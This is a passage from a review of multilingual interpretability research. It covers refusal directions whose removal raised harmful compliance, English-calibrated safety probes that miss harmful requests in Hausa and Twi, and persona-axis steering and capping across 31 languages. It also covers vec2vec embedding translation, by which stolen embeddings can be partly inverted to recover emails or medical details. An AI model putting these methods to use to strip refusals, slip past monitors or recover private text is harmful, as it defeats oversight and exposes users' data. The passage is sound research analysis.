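The English direction transferred to all three languages. The Belarusian direction also transferred well, except to Bashkir, where Δ was 0.13. The Bashkir and Tajik directions had no reliable effect even in their own languages. In Ivanova's results, however, removing the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 25% to 72% (a Δ of about 0.63), which is an exception to her conclusion that such directions cannot reliably change refusal in any language.

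The failure of the Bashkir direction is weak evidence against a shared code, because if a model seldom refuses in Bashkir, the difference between its states for harmful and harmless requests contains little refusal to extract. Adding the English direction is a better test, and it lowered compliance from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. Apparently, the later layers can at least partly turn the English direction into a refusal in these languages, even though harmful requests written in them rarely activate it.

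Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, looked for this missing activation in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful questions and also rewrote them to fit local culture. If r is the difference between harmful and harmless states in English and s is the same difference in another language, the share of the English signal that survives is

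retained = (r · s) / (r · r)

At layer 16 of Llama, Mistral and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 8 billion weights, less than 10% survived in nearly every case, and the share was sometimes negative. Swahili in Llama kept 27%, with a cosine of 0.46. English probes accurately separated harmful from harmless requests in English but often gave harmful requests in Hausa and Twi a low probability of being unsafe. Literal and culturally adapted questions produced nearly the same difference vector (cosine 0.95 to 0.996), so cultural wording explains little of the loss.

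The retained share depends on length as well as direction. For Swahili in Llama, s was about 0.6 times as long as r, which accounts for much of the drop from a cosine of 0.46 to a share of 27%. Oppong and colleagues' result shows that a monitor calibrated on English could miss harmful requests in these languages. Because they measured hidden states rather than the models' outputs, their result doesn't show that English steering would fail.

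### The Assistant persona in 31 languages

Yoo and colleagues studied a broader trait, the helpful "assistant" character that a chatbot adopts by default. Earlier researchers had defined an Assistant Axis in English as the model's average state during ordinary answers minus its average state when playing some other role. Yoo and colleagues calculated an axis for each of 31 languages in Qwen3-32B, using translations of 30 role descriptions and 50 questions. For the role-playing average, they used only answers that another model judged to be fully in character.

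The cosine with the English axis averaged 0.743 and ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. The average was 0.846 for languages with a large share of web pages and 0.577 for those with the smallest. Chance variation explains little of these differences, since two separate English runs had a cosine of 0.969 with each other and two Swahili runs had 0.886. The usual correction for noise, which divides by the square root of the product of these two values, raises the Swahili figure only to 0.41.

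Chinese was an exception to the trend. It has plenty of web text, but its axis had a cosine similarity of only 0.621 with the English axis. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the persona may include a component specific to Chinese, such as following rules on political topics. They could not test this without access to the training data.

The differences matter most for methods that depend on a threshold. Activation capping keeps a model in character by raising any state whose position along the axis falls below a floor. When the floor was calibrated on English, the model's default state was above it in English but below it in all 30 other languages, so the cap would alter ordinary answers in those languages.

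The differences mattered much less for steering. Yoo and colleagues told the model to play an amoral character and gave it harmful requests in nine languages. Without steering, it gave clear harmful help 51% of the time. Strong steering towards the assistant lowered this to 23%, and steering away raised it to 58%. When they steered away, a language's own axis produced 2.1 percentage points more harmful help than the English axis. When they steered towards the assistant, the own-language axis was significantly better only at the weakest setting, by 1.8 points.

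An English axis can therefore steer a model in other languages, though slightly less well than each language's own axis, even where the two directions differ considerably. Yoo and colleagues cite three other 2026 studies in which English vectors for reasoning, persona or refusal had effects in other languages. The main weakness of their study is that nobody checked the translations, and the model judging the answers may be less reliable in some languages. Poor translations would tend to make the axes for low-resource languages look more different from the English one.

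### Translating embeddings without any pairs

Researchers can move steering vectors between models with a rotation fitted to known pairs of words. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces vec2vec, a method that doesn't need pairs. It works on text embedders, which turn a whole passage into one vector. It requires a collection of vectors from an unknown embedder and the ability to run another embedder on different texts.

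Let F translate vectors from the unknown space into the known one, and let G translate back. Training combines four requirements:

- A separate network, trained to tell translated vectors from genuine ones, should fail to do so.
- A vector converted into the method's internal form and back into its own space should be unchanged.
- A vector translated by F and then by G should return to where it started, so training minimises ‖G(F(x)) − x‖².
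- Translation should preserve the dot product of any two vectors, so that F(x) · F(x′) is close to x · x′.

Matching two embedding spaces by their geometry alone can work only if the geometries are similar and the vectors are arranged irregularly enough to fit together in only one natural way. In the arithmetic experiment, no such method could identify the right relabelling among the 12,656 valid ones.

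Jha and colleagues trained the translators on two separate sets of a million short passages from questions and Wikipedia answers. They then checked how often a translated vector's nearest neighbour was the vector of the same text. The table covers pairs of embedders built on different base models, for which untranslated vectors matched 0% of the time on the training type of text:

| Texts | Number of candidates | Correct |
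|---|---|---|
| Questions and Wikipedia answers | 8,192 | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1–60% |
| Wikipedia text, into CLIP | 8,192 | 0–35% |
| Wikipedia text, out of CLIP | 8,192 | 0–72% |

This is strong evidence that text embedders have matching geometry on familiar kinds of text, and much weaker evidence beyond that. The CLIP results cover only CLIP's text vectors, so they are not evidence about photographs. The method is also fragile. Removing almost any one requirement reduced accuracy to zero in the pair the researchers tested, and they kept the best of several training runs.

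The result matters for privacy because organisations often store documents as embeddings. An attacker who steals only the vectors, and knows only that they represent English text, could translate them into a familiar embedding space and use existing tools to recover content. In a test on 50 Enron emails, these tools recovered some information from up to 80% of them, according to GPT-4o. The reconstructions were rough but could include names, dates and financial details. For medical records, the ten diseases nearest to a translated vector included a correct one in 9–36% of cases when the two embedders had different base models, and in 36–90% when they shared one. With the right embedder, the figure was 76–100%. For one pair of embedders, matching accuracy was 81% with about 50,000 stolen vectors but only 1% with 10,000.

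### English labels

Even when a tool transfers, its output may be misleading, because a vocabulary lens describes every state in words, and often in English ones.

Yoo and colleagues used the Jacobian lens to find the words that best described each language's Assistant Axis. The top word was "recommendations" or "policies" in 26 languages and "activities", "actions" or "subsidies" in four more. The cosines show that the axes differ more across languages than these words alone would suggest.

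Suppose the lens has a direction (1, 0, 0) for "recommendations" and no words for the other two coordinates. The axes (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 2) would both get the label "recommendations", although their cosine is only 0.2. The label correctly describes each axis's component along the first coordinate, but that component is smaller than the rest of the axis.

Labels for sparse features can be misleading. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that researchers name features after the examples that activate them most strongly. Claude 3 Sonnet's "Golden Gate Bridge" feature, for example, is usually active on inputs that have nothing to do with the bridge. If the strongest examples are in English, the name may fit weaker activations in other languages even less well.

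### Checks for a careful study

To interpret a cosine, researchers need to know how high it is for random states and how high it can be expected to get. Zeng and colleagues found that two random states in UniAR's middle layers had a cosine of about 0.75 if they came from the same modality and 0.65 if they came from different ones. A cosine of 0.65 between a picture and a sentence would therefore not be evidence that they are related. They subtracted the overall average from the states before comparing them. Yoo and colleagues repeated an extraction in one language, which shows the highest agreement one can expect between two languages.

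Probes need to be tested on data from sources they weren't trained on. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) used hidden states to predict language learners' proficiency from their writing. Agreement with human ratings averaged 0.587 on familiar collections and 0.379 on new ones, where 1 is perfect. The probes' lead over a simple baseline shrank from 0.141 to 0.043. The probes seem to have learned which languages and topics went with which scores.

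Feature dictionaries give better control over a model's output language when their training data is balanced across languages. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) compared autoencoders trained on English Wikipedia with others trained on multilingual Wikipedia, using the same design and the same 2.1 billion tokens. It used their features to make Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 write in a chosen language. For Gemma 2, the multilingual version did better on every measure of language control and text quality, in both translation and summarisation. The gains for Llama 3.1 were smaller.

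A balanced dictionary can still miss what a model uses. Qian and Scherrer calculate fidelity, 1 − ‖ĥ − h‖ / ‖h‖, where h is the model's state and ĥ is the dictionary's reconstruction of it, because low fidelity limits what an analysis of features can establish. If fidelity is lower for Swahili than for English, a Swahili feature may be missing because the dictionary is poor, rather than because the model lacks it. Comparing the feature readings with those from two or more lenses and a probe that doesn't use the vocabulary helps to distinguish these cases.

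The most informative check is to intervene in each language separately and score the result in that language, with random vectors of the same length as a control. The score should account for how the model behaved before the intervention. In Ivanova's figures, compliance in Tajik was 92% both before and after the removal of the Tajik direction, so the 92% afterward is not evidence of successful transfer.
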